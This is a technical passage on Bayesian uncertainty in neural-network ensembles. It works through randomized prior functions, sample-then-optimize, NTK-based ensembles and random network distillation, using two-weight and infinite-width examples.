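Suppose a linear model has two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, with an independent standard normal prior on each. The only training example is $x = (1, 0)$ with label 1, and the noise variance is 0.25. The inverse posterior covariance is diagonal, with entries $1/0.25 + 1 = 5$ and $1$, so the posterior variances are 0.2 for $\theta_1$ and 1 for $\theta_2$. The posterior mean is $(0.8, 0)$. The variance of $\theta_2$ stays at its prior value because the training example gives no information about that weight.

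The matching penalty is $0.25/1 = 0.25$. With it, one ensemble member finishes training at

$$\theta_1^* = 0.8\,\tilde y + 0.2\,\tilde\theta_1, \qquad \theta_2^* = \tilde\theta_2.$$

The noisy label adds $0.8^2 \times 0.25 = 0.16$ to the variance of $\theta_1$, and the prior sample adds $0.2^2 \times 1 = 0.04$. Together they give 0.2, as required. Here is how other training recipes compare, with $v$ for the variance of the random starting weights:

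| Training recipe | Variance of $\theta_1$ | Variance of $\theta_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.2 | 1 |
| Plain ensemble with weight decay | 0 | 0 |
| Plain ensemble without weight decay | 0 | $v$ |
| Noisy labels and weight decay | 0.16 | 0 |
| Frozen function and weight decay, clean labels | 0.04 | 1 |
| Frozen function, weight decay and noisy labels | 0.2 | 1 |
| Frozen function and noisy labels, no weight decay | 0.25 | $1 + v$ |

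With weight decay, all members of the plain ensemble make the same predictions. Adding only label noise restores most of the missing variance near the data but none away from it.

The example also shows that "far from the data" in a linear model depends on the direction of an input relative to the training inputs, so ordinary distance can be misleading. At an input $(a, b)$, the posterior variance of the prediction is $0.2a^2 + b^2$. At $(10, 0)$, which is ten times the training input, this variance is 20, compared with 100 under the prior. The single observation has removed 80% of the prior variance there, but none at $(0, 1)$.

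### What happens when a condition fails

Practical implementations rarely meet all the conditions of the lemma. The general algorithm in the same paper accepts either Gaussian noise or bootstrap resampling, includes no weight penalty, and trains a neural network with the Adam optimizer. Osband and colleagues call their linear analysis, which includes a bound on the reward an exploring agent loses, a set of "sanity checks" for their method.

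#### Linearity

The substitution in the proof relies on the sum of two linear functions being a linear function with summed weights. Neural networks don't have this property. For example, suppose a neuron outputs $\max(0, \theta x)$ and the input is $x = 1$. A frozen neuron with weight $\tilde\theta = -1$ outputs 0 and a trainable neuron with weight $w = 2$ outputs 2, so their sum is 2. A single neuron with the summed weight of 1 outputs 1. Anchoring and frozen functions are therefore different methods for neural networks, and the lemma's guarantee covers neither.

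In *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020) name linearity in the weights as a condition for exact samples. They note that neural networks generally violate this condition, although very wide ones nearly satisfy it close to their starting weights.

A developer could make the lemma apply to a network by freezing every layer except the last. But the posterior is then exact only for the features the frozen layers produce, so the proof does not rule out feature collapse.

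#### Gaussian noise of the right size

If a member perturbs its labels with variance $\tau^2$ instead of 0.25, the variance of $\theta_1$ in the example is $0.64\tau^2 + 0.04$. With clean labels, this variance is 0.04, a fifth of the correct value. With $\tau^2 = 1$, it is 0.68, more than three times the correct value. The variance of $\theta_2$ stays at 1 in both cases. The wrong noise level therefore distorts the uncertainty only in directions where there are data.

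Each member must also draw its label noise once and keep it throughout training. If it drew new noise on every pass through the data, the noise would average out, and the member would converge to the same weights as with clean labels. When the noise variance differs between examples and is known, He and colleagues divide each example's squared error by its noise variance, which restores the equal-noise case.

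Replacing Gaussian noise with the bootstrap can raise or lower the variance. In the example, resampling one data point with replacement always returns that point, so the variance of $\theta_1$ is 0.04. Under the 50% inclusion scheme that Osband and colleagues use for their agents, a member that doesn't receive the point keeps its prior sample. Across the ensemble, $\theta_1$ then has a variance of 0.68 and a mean of 0.4 instead of 0.8. A single data point is the worst case for resampling, and these distortions should shrink when many examples cover the same direction. With either scheme, $\theta_2$ still has a variance of 1.

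#### The matching penalty

With a general penalty strength $\lambda$, the variance of $\theta_1$ in the example is

$$\frac{0.25 + \lambda^2}{(1+\lambda)^2}.$$

The variance is 0.25 with no penalty, 0.2 at the matching value $\lambda = 0.25$, and about 0.31 at $\lambda = 1$. The matching value gives the smallest variance of any $\lambda$, and this is not specific to the numbers chosen here.

For any penalty strength, a trainable part that starts at zero ends up as a linear function of the residuals it has to fit. The member's weights are $\tilde\theta + G(\tilde y - X\tilde\theta)$ for some matrix $G$, and their deviation from the ensemble average is

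$$(I - GX)(\tilde\theta - \bar\theta) + G(\tilde y - y).$$

If the true weights come from the prior, the error of the ensemble average has the same covariance as a member's deviation from that average. The posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimator, so no choice of $G$ can make this covariance smaller than the posterior's. Therefore, in a linear model with the right prior and label noise, a wrong penalty makes the ensemble too uncertain but never too confident.

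Dropping the penalty is therefore fairly harmless in the linear case. A trainable part with random starting weights adds still more variance, the extra $v$ in the table, because training doesn't remove those weights in directions without data. This again makes the uncertainty estimate more cautious, but it also makes the effective prior wider than the one the developer wrote down.

#### Training to the optimum

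The same argument covers training that stops early. At every step, gradient descent from $w = 0$ also produces a linear function of the residuals, so the variance starts at the prior's value and stays at or above the posterior's. If training in the example stops when the member is halfway to its optimum, the variance of $\theta_1$ is 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the average prediction is 0.4 instead of 0.8.

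Reaching the optimum is hard when the labels are pure noise, and part of the problem always is. A member's solution splits into the posterior mean, which depends on the labels, and a deviation from it, which doesn't depend on them. Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based Inference for Large Linear Models with Application to Linearised Laplace*, compute the two separately. They fit the mean once, then obtain each deviation $z$ by fitting random noise $\epsilon$:

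$$\min_z\; \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\|Xz - \epsilon\|^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}\|z - \tilde\theta\|^2,$$

with a prior mean of zero. Features can't predict random noise well, so gradients computed from small batches of data vary a lot. Antorán and colleagues move the noise into the penalty instead:

$$\min_z\; \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\|Xz\|^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}\left\|z - \tilde\theta - \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma^2}X^\top\epsilon\right\|^2.$$

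Moving the random part into a term whose gradient needs no sampling of the data leaves the minimum unchanged. This provably lowers the gradient variance at the start of training, but near the end it does so only if the data determine the weights weakly relative to the prior. The method was practical for a linear approximation of an image classifier with 11 million weights, trained on 50,000 images in 100 classes.

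Lin, Antorán and colleagues (2023) apply a similar approach to Gaussian processes in *Sampling from Gaussian Process Posteriors using Stochastic Gradient Descent* and find that the samples are often accurate before the optimizer converges. Incomplete training is therefore less of a concern for linear problems than the lemma alone suggests.

#### Independent priors

If all the members in the example share one frozen function, they have the same $\theta_2$. At $(0, 1)$ they all predict the same arbitrary random number, which is worse than the plain ensemble, whose members all predict zero. If the frozen weights of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, the expected disagreement about $\theta_2$ falls from 1 to 0.5, while for $\theta_1$ it falls only from 0.2 to 0.18. Sharing reduces disagreement most away from the data, where the prior is the only source of variance.

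The frozen weights must also be independent of the label noise. Otherwise the covariance calculation in the proof has a cross term, and the result does not equal $S$.

#### Enough members

Each member is an exact posterior sample, but the variance of a handful of samples is a rough estimate. For $K$ normal samples, its typical relative error is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is about 71% for 5 members, 32% for 20 and 14% for 100. With 5 members, about one ensemble in four underestimates the variance at a given input by more than half. These figures assume division by $K-1$; dividing by $K$ instead makes the estimate from 5 members 20% too low on average.

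A small ensemble can also miss uncertainty. The weight vectors of 5 members can differ from one another in at most 4 independent directions. In a model with 100 features, this leaves a 96-dimensional set of inputs on which all 5 members make the same prediction, whatever the posterior variance there. An input chosen without reference to the ensemble is unlikely to fall in that set, but a search for inputs with low disagreement could easily find one that does.

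### The linear epinet

Osband, Wen and colleagues prove a similar result for the epinet, but only in the limit of a long epistemic index. Their Theorem 4 concerns an epinet in which every part is linear:

$$f(x, z) = \zeta^\top x + z^\top(\eta + \sigma_0 P_0)\,x.$$

The vector $\zeta$ is the base network, $\eta$ is the learnable part, and $P_0$ is the fixed random part. $P_0$ is a matrix with one row per index dimension and one column per feature, and each column is a random unit vector. The prior on the true weights has mean zero and covariance $\sigma_0^2 I$. During training, the label for example $i$ is $y_i + \sigma c_i^\top z$, where $c_i$ is also a random unit vector and stays fixed. The loss is the squared error averaged over $z$, plus a total penalty of $\sigma^2/\sigma_0^2$ times the squared norms of $\zeta$ and $\eta$.

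According to the theorem, the distribution of $f(\cdot, z)$ over random draws of $z$ converges to the exact posterior as the index dimension $D_Z$ grows, with the dataset held fixed.

The proof starts by averaging over $z$. Write $W = \eta + \sigma_0 P_0$. Since $z$ has mean zero and identity covariance, the average squared error on one example splits into two parts:

$$(\zeta^\top x_i - y_i)^2 + \|W x_i - \sigma c_i\|^2.$$

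The part with $\zeta$ is ordinary regression with weight decay, and its solution is the posterior mean for any $D_Z$. In the part with $W$, each row has its own regression problem, which fits a frozen random function plus trainable weights to random noise. Up to a scaling factor of $1/\sqrt{D_Z}$, this is the frozen-function problem of Lemma 3 with all labels set to zero. A linear epinet is in effect an ensemble of $D_Z$ members, combined using random weights given by the index.

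Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$W = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_i c_i x_i^\top + \frac{1}{\sigma_0}P_0\right)S.$$

The variance of the prediction at $x$ over draws of $z$ is $x^\top W^\top W x$. Multiplying out $W^\top W$ produces inner products among the random vectors $c_i$ and the columns of $P_0$. Each vector's inner product with itself is 1, and the inner products between different vectors approach zero as $D_Z$ grows, because independent random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. $W^\top W$ therefore approaches $S\,S^{-1}S = S$.

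In the two-weight example, the epinet's variance for $\theta_2$ is exactly 1 at any $D_Z$. Its variance for $\theta_1$ is $0.2 + 0.16\,c^\top p$, where $c$ is the noise vector of the single training example and $p$ is the first column of $P_0$. Because the size of $c^\top p$ is typically $1/\sqrt{D_Z}$, the variance for $\theta_1$ is off by about 0.06 when $D_Z = 8$ and about 0.03 when $D_Z = 30$, the two settings in the published experiments.

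The linear example is an easy case because it has only two weights. If the model has more features than index dimensions, $W$ has too few rows to distinguish all inputs, and the epinet has the same kind of blind spot as a small ensemble. Leaving out the perturbation $\sigma c_i^\top z$, as in the main classification experiments, reduces the variance of $\theta_1$ in the linear example to 0.04, the same as for an ensemble with clean labels.

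### Earlier versions of the idea

He and colleagues trace the method to astrophysics, where researchers simulate how galaxies form from small variations in the density of the early universe. Someone studying a rare giant cluster needs a random starting field that contains a suitable density peak. Generating fields at random until one has such a peak is slow. van de Weygaert and Bertschinger, in *Constraining Peaks in Gaussian Primordial Density Fields*, recount how the solution developed. Bertschinger published a way to sample constrained fields in 1987, but it needed an iterative search and became prohibitively slow with more than two constraints. In 1991 Hoffman and Ribak found a direct method that could handle a few hundred:

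1. Draw a random field from the prior and ignore the constraints.
2. Compute the values that this field happens to give to the constrained quantities.
3. Subtract the average field that would have those values, which leaves a random residual.
4. Add the average field that has the desired values.

The unconstrained field corresponds to the frozen function, and steps 3 and 4 correct it where the constraints apply. Far from any constraint, the correction is close to zero, so the original random field is almost unchanged.

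The method works because the residual's statistical properties don't depend on the values of the constraints. *Cosmic Web & Caustic Skeleton* (2022) attributes this to two special conditions, a Gaussian field and linear constraints, which correspond to the assumptions in Lemma 3. The method can fail when these conditions don't hold. *Constrained realizations and minimum variance reconstruction of non-Gaussian random fields* points out that for a lognormal field, whose logarithm is Gaussian, the variance of the residual does depend on the constraint values. The remedy in that case is to apply the method to the logarithm and then take the exponential. This works because a known transformation makes the field Gaussian, but no such transformation is available for neural networks in general.

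In the notation of Lemma 3, the correction is

$$\theta^* = \tilde\theta + X^\top\left(XX^\top + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_0^2}I\right)^{-1}(\tilde y - X\tilde\theta).$$

Antorán and colleagues identify this formula as Matheron's rule and cite Journel and Huijbregts (1978), which predates the astrophysical work. The formula requires inverting a matrix with one row per training example, so the computation grows with the cube of the dataset's size. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that the formula and the optimization approach are equivalent. A developer can therefore train by gradient descent instead of inverting the matrix.

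Researchers who reconstruct images or signals from indirect measurements call the same approach "randomize-then-optimize". DTU Compute's *Sparse Bayesian Inference with Regularized Gaussians* (2023) extends it by replacing the squared penalty with one that favours sparse solutions. Perturbing the data and minimizing still produces a well-defined distribution, but the prior is only implicit. Changing the penalty in an ensemble likewise makes it hard to work out which prior the ensemble represents.

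In machine learning, this method is usually called "sample-then-optimize". The name appears in the title of a paper on Bayesian linear models that Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani presented at the 2017 workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. Antorán and colleagues credit the method to Papandreou and Yuille (2010).

Sample-then-optimize needs no frozen function, and reduces to a plain ensemble, when the labels contain no noise, each member's starting weights are a sample from the prior, and gradient descent runs without weight decay until the fit is exact. In the two-weight example with the noise removed, $\theta_1$ goes to 1 in every member and $\theta_2$ keeps its random starting value, so their variances are 0 and 1, as in the exact posterior. He and colleagues give the example of a very wide network in which only the last layer trains, and show that the match with the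 posterior fails once all the layers train, even at infinite width.

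## Proofs for infinitely wide networks

The results for linear models carry over to a neural network if training changes its output linearly, as it does for infinitely wide networks. Lee, Xiao and colleagues showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (2019) that such a network trains like a linear model whose features are the network's gradients at its starting weights. With squared-error loss, the trained predictions follow a Gaussian process with a known mean and variance, so plain ensembles, ensembles with frozen functions and RND can be compared by formula.

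### The two kernels

Take a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units and no biases:

$$f(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}\;\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \max(0,\, w_j\cdot x).$$

The weights $a_j$ and $w_j$ start as independent standard normal variables, and the inputs have length 1. The factor $\sqrt{2/n}$ keeps the variance of the initial output at 1 for any width.

The NNGP kernel, $\mathcal{K}(x,x')$, is the covariance between the outputs at two inputs over random starting weights (the letters stand for "neural network Gaussian process"). The output is a sum of $n$ independent terms, so it becomes normally distributed as $n$ grows. An untrained network of infinite width is therefore a random draw from a Gaussian process with kernel $\mathcal{K}$. For two inputs separated by an angle $\rho$, in radians, the example network has

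$$\mathcal{K} = \frac{\sin\rho + (\pi-\rho)\cos\rho}{\pi}.$$

This is 1 for identical inputs, 0.609 at 60 degrees and 0 for opposite inputs.

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how training on one input changes the output at another. It is the inner product of the gradients with respect to all the weights:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

If the output at $x'$ is too high by $e$, a small gradient step of size $\eta$ on half the squared error lowers the output at $x$ by about $\eta\,\Theta(x,x')\,e$. In a finite network, $\Theta$ depends on the random starting weights and changes during training, but at infinite width it doesn't depend on those weights and stays constant. He and colleagues credit the infinite-width result to Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018).

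The two kernels are related. The gradient with respect to an output weight $a_j$ is the scaled output of hidden unit $j$, and multiplying these gradients at two inputs and summing over the units gives $\mathcal{K}$. The hidden weights supply the rest:

$$\Theta = \mathcal{K} + \frac{(\pi-\rho)\cos\rho}{\pi}.$$

In the example, $\Theta$ is 2 for identical inputs and 0.942 for inputs 60 degrees apart. At any depth, as in the example, the last layer contributes $\mathcal{K}$ to $\Theta$ and the earlier layers contribute $\Theta-\mathcal{K}$. With this scaling and this type of unit, each layer of weights adds an equal amount to $\Theta(x,x)$, so in a network with ten layers of weights, $\Theta(x,x)$ is ten times $\mathcal{K}(x,x)$.

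### What training does to a plain ensemble

Let $X$ be the training inputs, $y$ their labels and $f_0$ the network's function before training. Gradient descent with very small steps, run to convergence on squared error, gives

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) - A(x)\,[f_0(X) - y], \qquad A(x) = \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}.$$

The term in square brackets is the starting error on the training data. The row of numbers $A(x)$ determines how much of the correction for each training input reaches $x$. Rearranging separates the part that depends on the labels from the part that depends on the random start:

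$$f_\infty(x) = A(x)\,y + \big[f_0(x) - A(x)f_0(X)\big].$$

The first term is the same for every ensemble member. The second has mean zero and is whatever remains of the starting function after training has cancelled it at the training inputs. The ensemble's average prediction is therefore $A(x)\,y$. Its disagreement is the variance of the second term, which for any starting kernel $k$ equals

$$v_k(x) = k(x,x) - 2A(x)\,k(X,x) + A(x)\,k(X,X)\,A(x)^\top.$$

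For a plain ensemble, $k$ is $\mathcal{K}$. The full covariance between two inputs $x$ and $x'$ has the same structure:

$$k(x,x') - A(x)k(X,x') - k(x,X)A(x')^\top + A(x)k(X,X)A(x')^\top.$$

Suppose the example network has one training input and the new input is 60 degrees away from it. Then $A = 0.942/2 = 0.471$, and the variance is $1 - 2(0.471)(0.609) + 0.471^2 = 0.648$. Training has removed about a third of the starting variance of 1.

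In a Bayesian posterior, the same kernel sets the prior variance and determines how far the data reach. A plain ensemble uses two kernels. Its members start with covariance $\mathcal{K}$, while $\Theta$ controls how corrections spread. If $\Theta$ were a multiple of $\mathcal{K}$, the multiple would cancel in $A(x)$ and the variance would reduce to

$$\mathcal{K}(x,x) - \mathcal{K}(x,X)\,\mathcal{K}(X,X)^{-1}\,\mathcal{K}(X,x),$$

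the posterior variance for noiseless labels. But the two kernels are not generally proportional. In the example, their ratio is 2 for identical inputs, 1.55 at 60 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees. The ensemble's average is the posterior mean for a prior with kernel $\Theta$, while its variance belongs to neither prior. At 60 degrees the posterior variance is 0.629 under $\mathcal{K}$ and 1.556 under $\Theta$, against the ensemble's 0.648.

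Training only the last layer removes the mismatch, because the training kernel is then $\mathcal{K}$ as well, but the earlier layers never learn anything.

### Adding the missing variance

He and colleagues train all the layers and change the starting function instead. They want each member to start as a draw from a Gaussian process with kernel $\Theta$, which means adding a random function with covariance $\Theta-\mathcal{K}$. An ordinary frozen copy of the network would not work because its covariance is $\mathcal{K}$. Their construction for one ensemble member is:

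1. Draw the starting weights $\theta_0$ as usual.
2. Draw a second, independent set of weights from the same distribution. Set its last-layer entries to zero and call the result $\theta^*$.
3. Define the fixed function $\delta(x) = \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot\theta^*$.
4. Train the weights $\theta$ so that $f(x,\theta)+\delta(x)$ fits the labels, starting from $\theta_0$.

In the example network, with $\tilde w_j$ for the second set of hidden weights, the fixed function is

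$$\delta(x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}\sum_{j\,:\,w_j\cdot x>0} a_j\,(\tilde w_j\cdot x).$$

The original weights $w_j$ determine which hidden units are on, and the new weights $\tilde w_j$ determine the values those units output.

With $\theta_0$ fixed, $\delta(x)$ is a weighted sum of normal random variables, so $\delta$ is a Gaussian process. Its covariance is the inner product of the gradients with respect to the parameters of every layer but the last, which is the finite-width version of $\Theta-\mathcal{K}$. At infinite width, this covariance no longer depends on $\theta_0$, so $\delta$ is independent of the initial function $f_0$ even though both use $\theta_0$. The covariances of independent functions add, so $f_0+\delta$ has covariance $\mathcal{K}+(\Theta-\mathcal{K})=\Theta$.

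Since $\delta$ doesn't depend on the trainable weights, adding it leaves the network's gradients unchanged, and $\Theta$ still governs training. Putting $\Theta$ in place of $k$ in the variance formula gives

$$v_\Theta(x) = \Theta(x,x) - \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x).$$

This is the posterior variance under a prior with kernel $\Theta$. Each trained member is therefore an exact sample from that posterior, and the average prediction is the same as for a plain ensemble.

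For noisy labels, He and colleagues reuse the perturbed labels and matching penalty from the lemma for linear models. They prefer a penalty that pulls the weights towards $\theta_0$, because the linear description of training holds only near the starting weights. They also give a version that pulls the weights towards zero, but caution that the linear description can't be expected to hold throughout training in that case.

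Standard software can compute $\delta(x)$ with one Jacobian-vector product, which takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes. A developer can compute the values for the training inputs once and store them. Each member needs three sets of weights in memory instead of one. He and colleagues also describe a variant that trains the linear approximation itself in place of the network. Its members are exact posterior samples at any width, but each has a slightly different prior, given by the NTK of its own random network.

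### Why this ensemble is never less uncertain

He et al. prove that at infinite width, their ensemble's uncertainty is at least as large as a plain ensemble's at every input. Their proof uses matrix identities known as Schur complements, but the variance formula gives a shorter proof.

The row $A(x)$ depends only on $\Theta$, so it is the same for both ensembles. With $A(x)$ fixed, every term of $v_k(x)$ is linear in the starting kernel $k$. Since $\Theta = \mathcal{K} + (\Theta-\mathcal{K})$, it follows that

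$$v_\Theta(x) = v_{\mathcal{K}}(x) + v_{\Theta-\mathcal{K}}(x).$$

The kernel $\Theta-\mathcal{K}$ is positive semidefinite and is the covariance of the random function $\delta$. The last term is therefore the variance of $\delta(x) - A(x)\,\delta(X)$, which cannot be negative. At 60 degrees in the example, the two terms are 0.648 and 0.908, which add up to 1.556.

The argument still holds with label noise. With noise variance $\sigma^2$ and the matching penalty, $A(x)$ becomes $\Theta(x,X)[\Theta(X,X)+\sigma^2 I]^{-1}$ and both variances gain the same extra term, $\sigma^2 A(x)A(x)^\top$. Their difference is still the variance left over from $\delta$. The same inequality holds for covariances, and therefore for the variance of any weighted sum of predictions at several inputs.

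The proof compares two ensembles and doesn't establish that the plain one is overconfident. He et al. also show that a plain ensemble is at least as uncertain as the posterior under $\mathcal{K}$. That posterior predicts $f_0(x)$ from $f_0(X)$ with the best weights for functions drawn from $\mathcal{K}$, whereas the ensemble uses $A(x)$, the best weights for a different prior. A developer who takes $\mathcal{K}$ as the prior would find a plain ensemble slightly too cautious, while one who takes $\Theta$ as the prior would find it overconfident. He et al. say that no general rule determines when the extra caution helps, because the model is always wrong to some degree, but they expect it to help when test data differ from training data.

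The result also assumes an ensemble with infinitely many members. With only a few, the variance estimate can by chance be lower than a plain ensemble's at some inputs.

### Adding an ordinary frozen network

Osband and colleagues add a frozen network multiplied by a prior scale instead of the specially built $\delta$. The variance formula also gives the effect of their method in this limit. The result below is derived from that formula, not quoted from the papers.

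Suppose each member is $f(x) + \beta p(x)$, where $p$ is an independent frozen network with the same architecture and initialization as $f$, and $\beta$ is the prior scale. The labels contain no added noise, there is no weight penalty, and training converges. Before training, the member's covariance is

$$\mathcal{K} + \beta^2\mathcal{K} = (1+\beta^2)\,\mathcal{K}.$$

The frozen part has no effect on the gradients, so training still uses $\Theta$ and $A(x)$ is unchanged. Because the formula is linear in the starting kernel, the trained variance is

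$$v(x) = (1+\beta^2)\,v_{\mathcal{K}}(x).$$

The predictive variance grows by the same factor at every input. A prior scale of 1 doubles it, and a scale of 3 multiplies it by ten. The mean prediction doesn't change, and neither does the ranking of inputs by uncertainty, so a system that flags the most uncertain 5% of inputs would flag the same ones. If a plain ensemble has almost no variance at an unfamiliar input, a frozen network of the same architecture at a moderate scale adds almost none there.

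The table shows the variances in the example network after training on a single input:

| Angle from the training input | Plain ensemble, output layer trained | Plain ensemble, all layers trained | With a frozen network, $\beta=1$ | With $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| 60° | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 1.56 |
| 90° | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.85 | 1.95 |
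| 180° | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The function $\delta$ changes the shape of the uncertainty as well as its size. It triples the plain ensemble's variance at 30 degrees but doubles it at 180 degrees.

A frozen network with a different architecture can also change the shape of the variance. If its starting kernel is $\mathcal{K}_p$, the variance is $v_{\mathcal{K}}(x) + \beta^2 v_{\mathcal{K}_p}(x)$, and the second term need not be proportional to the first. In this limit, the frozen network's architecture therefore affects which inputs count as unfamiliar, and the prior scale $\beta$ sets the size of that effect. Label noise also breaks the exact proportionality, because the term $\sigma^2 A(x)A(x)^\top$ doesn't grow with $\beta$.

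This derivation is hard to reconcile with the failure that motivated randomized prior functions, in which plain ensembles agree away from the data, for example when every label is zero. In the infinite-width formula, labels have no effect on the variance, so an ensemble trained on zeros disagrees as much as one trained on any other labels, and the frozen network only adds to that disagreement. Small networks, weight decay or a very small initial output could each explain the discrepancy.

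Every method in the table can also give zero uncertainty at some inputs far from the training data. If a network has no biases and uses this type of unit, multiplying its input by 10 multiplies its output by 10. The same holds for the frozen network and for $\delta$. Members that agree at a training input therefore also agree at an input ten times as long in the same direction. An infinitely wide network, like a linear model, can thus have a prior under which the training data fully determine the output at a distant input. Adding biases removes this exact symmetry.

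### Random network distillation as an ensemble

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, apply the infinite-width equations to RND. Write $h$ for the predictor, $g$ for the frozen target and $e = h-g$ for the error before squaring. Training pushes the error at the training inputs to zero, so the final error is

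$$e_\infty(x) = e_0(x) - A(x)\,e_0(X).$$

This is the leftover term of a plain ensemble, with the starting error $e_0$ in place of the starting function $f_0$. The predictor and target are independent random networks, so if they have the same architecture, $e_0$ has covariance $2\mathcal{K}$. By linearity, the expected squared error after training is then $2v_{\mathcal{K}}(x)$, twice the variance of a plain ensemble.

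#### The factor of one half

The abstract describes the squared error as equivalent to the ensemble variance, and Corollary 3.2 in the preprint sets the expected squared error equal to the variance. But the corollary's proof sketch and Theorem 3.4 divide the squared error by 2, which is correct. With no training data, for example, the squared difference between two independent random outputs, each with variance 1, averages 2, while an ensemble of such outputs has variance 1.

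The missing factor makes no difference when an agent ranks states by novelty or divides the bonus by a running estimate of its scale. It matters when a developer reuses a threshold tuned on ensemble variance or adds the RND error to an estimate of the label noise.

The doubling also agrees with the rule for frozen networks. An RND error is what a randomized-prior member predicts when every label is zero and the prior scale $\beta$ is 1, so the factor $1+\beta^2$ equals 2.

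The equality holds only if the predictor and target share an architecture, but in some designs the predictor has extra layers. The expected squared error is then the plain-ensemble variance for the predictor's architecture plus a second nonnegative term from the target, both computed with the predictor's NTK. The second term can have a different shape from the first, so half the sum no longer equals the ensemble variance.

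#### Several outputs from one network

Zanger and colleagues prove that the outputs of an RND model are independent at infinite width, even though they share hidden layers. Each output has its own random weights in the last layer, and the gradients of different outputs have an inner product of zero, so training one output leaves the others unchanged.

The errors of $H$ outputs at one input are then $H$ independent normal numbers with variance $2v_{\mathcal{K}}(x)$. By Theorem 3.4, half their mean square has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble with $H+1$ members:

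$$\frac{1}{2H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} e_i(x)^2 \;\sim\; \frac{v_{\mathcal{K}}(x)}{H}\,\chi^2_H.$$

Here $\chi^2_H$ is the chi-squared distribution with $H$ degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of $H$ squared independent standard normal variables. The ensemble needs one extra member because estimating its average uses one degree of freedom. RND's average error is known to be zero, so it doesn't need to be estimated.

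Under this distribution, estimates from few outputs can be unreliable. With one output, the halved error falls below a tenth of the true variance about 25% of the time. With ten outputs, this happens less than once in 5,000 cases. With 512 outputs, the typical relative error is about 6%.

#### A target that gives posterior samples

Standard RND inherits the plain ensemble's mismatch between $\mathcal{K}$ and $\Theta$. Zanger and colleagues remove it by replacing the target with the function that He and colleagues add to their ensemble members. They call the result Bayesian RND. For one output, the new target is

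$$\tilde g(x) = \nabla_\theta h(x,\theta_0)\cdot\psi^*,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the predictor's starting weights and $\psi^*$ is a second random set of weights with its last layer set to zero. The starting error now has covariance $\mathcal{K} + (\Theta-\mathcal{K}) = \Theta$. After training, the error at $x$ is normal with mean zero and variance $v_\Theta(x)$, the posterior variance under a prior with kernel $\Theta$. The factor of one half doesn't appear, because the target supplies only the missing part of $\Theta$ and not a second copy of $\mathcal{K}$.

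Before squaring, each output's error is an exact sample of how far a posterior function lies from the posterior mean. A complete posterior sample therefore takes three steps:

1. Estimate the posterior mean $A(x)\,y$ with a network trained on the real labels.
2. Pick one output of the Bayesian RND model at random.
3. Add that output's error, with its sign, to the estimated mean.

Using the same output at every input gives one consistent random function, which an agent needs to follow a single hypothesis for an episode. A model with $H$ outputs supplies at most $H$ independent samples. Computing the mean in step 1 usually requires averaging an ensemble, because the output of a single trained network still includes a contribution from its starting function. In the infinite-width limit, one network is enough if its starting function is subtracted from its output throughout training, because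 that contribution is then zero.

#### A numerical test

Zanger and colleagues checked how quickly finite networks approach these equalities. They drew 10 training inputs and 5,000 test inputs from a three-dimensional standard normal distribution. Each training label was the sum of the input's three coordinates minus twice their product. The models were two-layer networks of varying width, trained with full-batch gradient descent. They compared the variance of 512 separately trained networks with the error of a single RND model with 512 outputs, and made the same comparison for the Bayesian versions.

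In both comparisons, the average squared difference between the two uncertainty estimates fell sharply as the networks became wider. At individual test inputs, the estimates became more correlated and closer in scale. Some difference would remain even at infinite width, because each estimate uses a limited number of random draws. With 512 draws for each estimate, the typical relative difference would be about 9%, calculated from the chi-squared distribution.

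This is good evidence that the algebra describes finite networks of this kind. But the problem is tiny, and the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. RND and an ensemble could also agree and both underestimate the uncertainty on unfamiliar data.

### What the limit leaves out

#### Feature learning

In the infinite-width limit, each weight moves so little during training that the network's features stay essentially as they were at random initialization. The kernels depend on the architecture and the scale of the initial weights, not on the labels. Training therefore can't cause feature collapse, in which the network learns to treat an unfamiliar input like a familiar one, but it also can't teach the network to ignore differences irrelevant to the task. This means the proofs don't cover feature collapse, one of the main reasons to doubt ensembles. Zanger and colleagues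 list the relationship between RND and ensembles in networks that learn features as an open question.

Lee and colleagues report excellent agreement between the predictions of networks of practical size and those of their linear approximations. Their variance can still differ, because a finite network has further sources of variation. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* shows that the NTK of a finite network is random and differs between ensemble members, which adds variance that shrinks in inverse proportion to the width. One of the added terms depends on the labels and disappears when they are all zero, so the conclusion that labels have no effect on the variance is exact only in the infinite-width limit.

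The same work tested two types of ensemble. In both, each member's starting function was subtracted from its output. Members of the first type shared the same initial trainable weights and differed only in an added random network that stayed fixed during training. Members of the second type had different initial weights. At infinite width, the first type would have exactly the same variance as a plain ensemble, and the second would have none.

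The trained networks behaved differently. The table gives the AUROC for detecting images from another dataset, which is the probability that a random image from that dataset has higher variance than a random test image. Chance level is 0.5. Each ensemble had five members trained on 50,000 images.

| Training images | Foreign images | Plain ensemble | Differs only in the frozen network | Starting function subtracted |
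|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SVHN house numbers | 0.557 | 0.455 | 0.554 |
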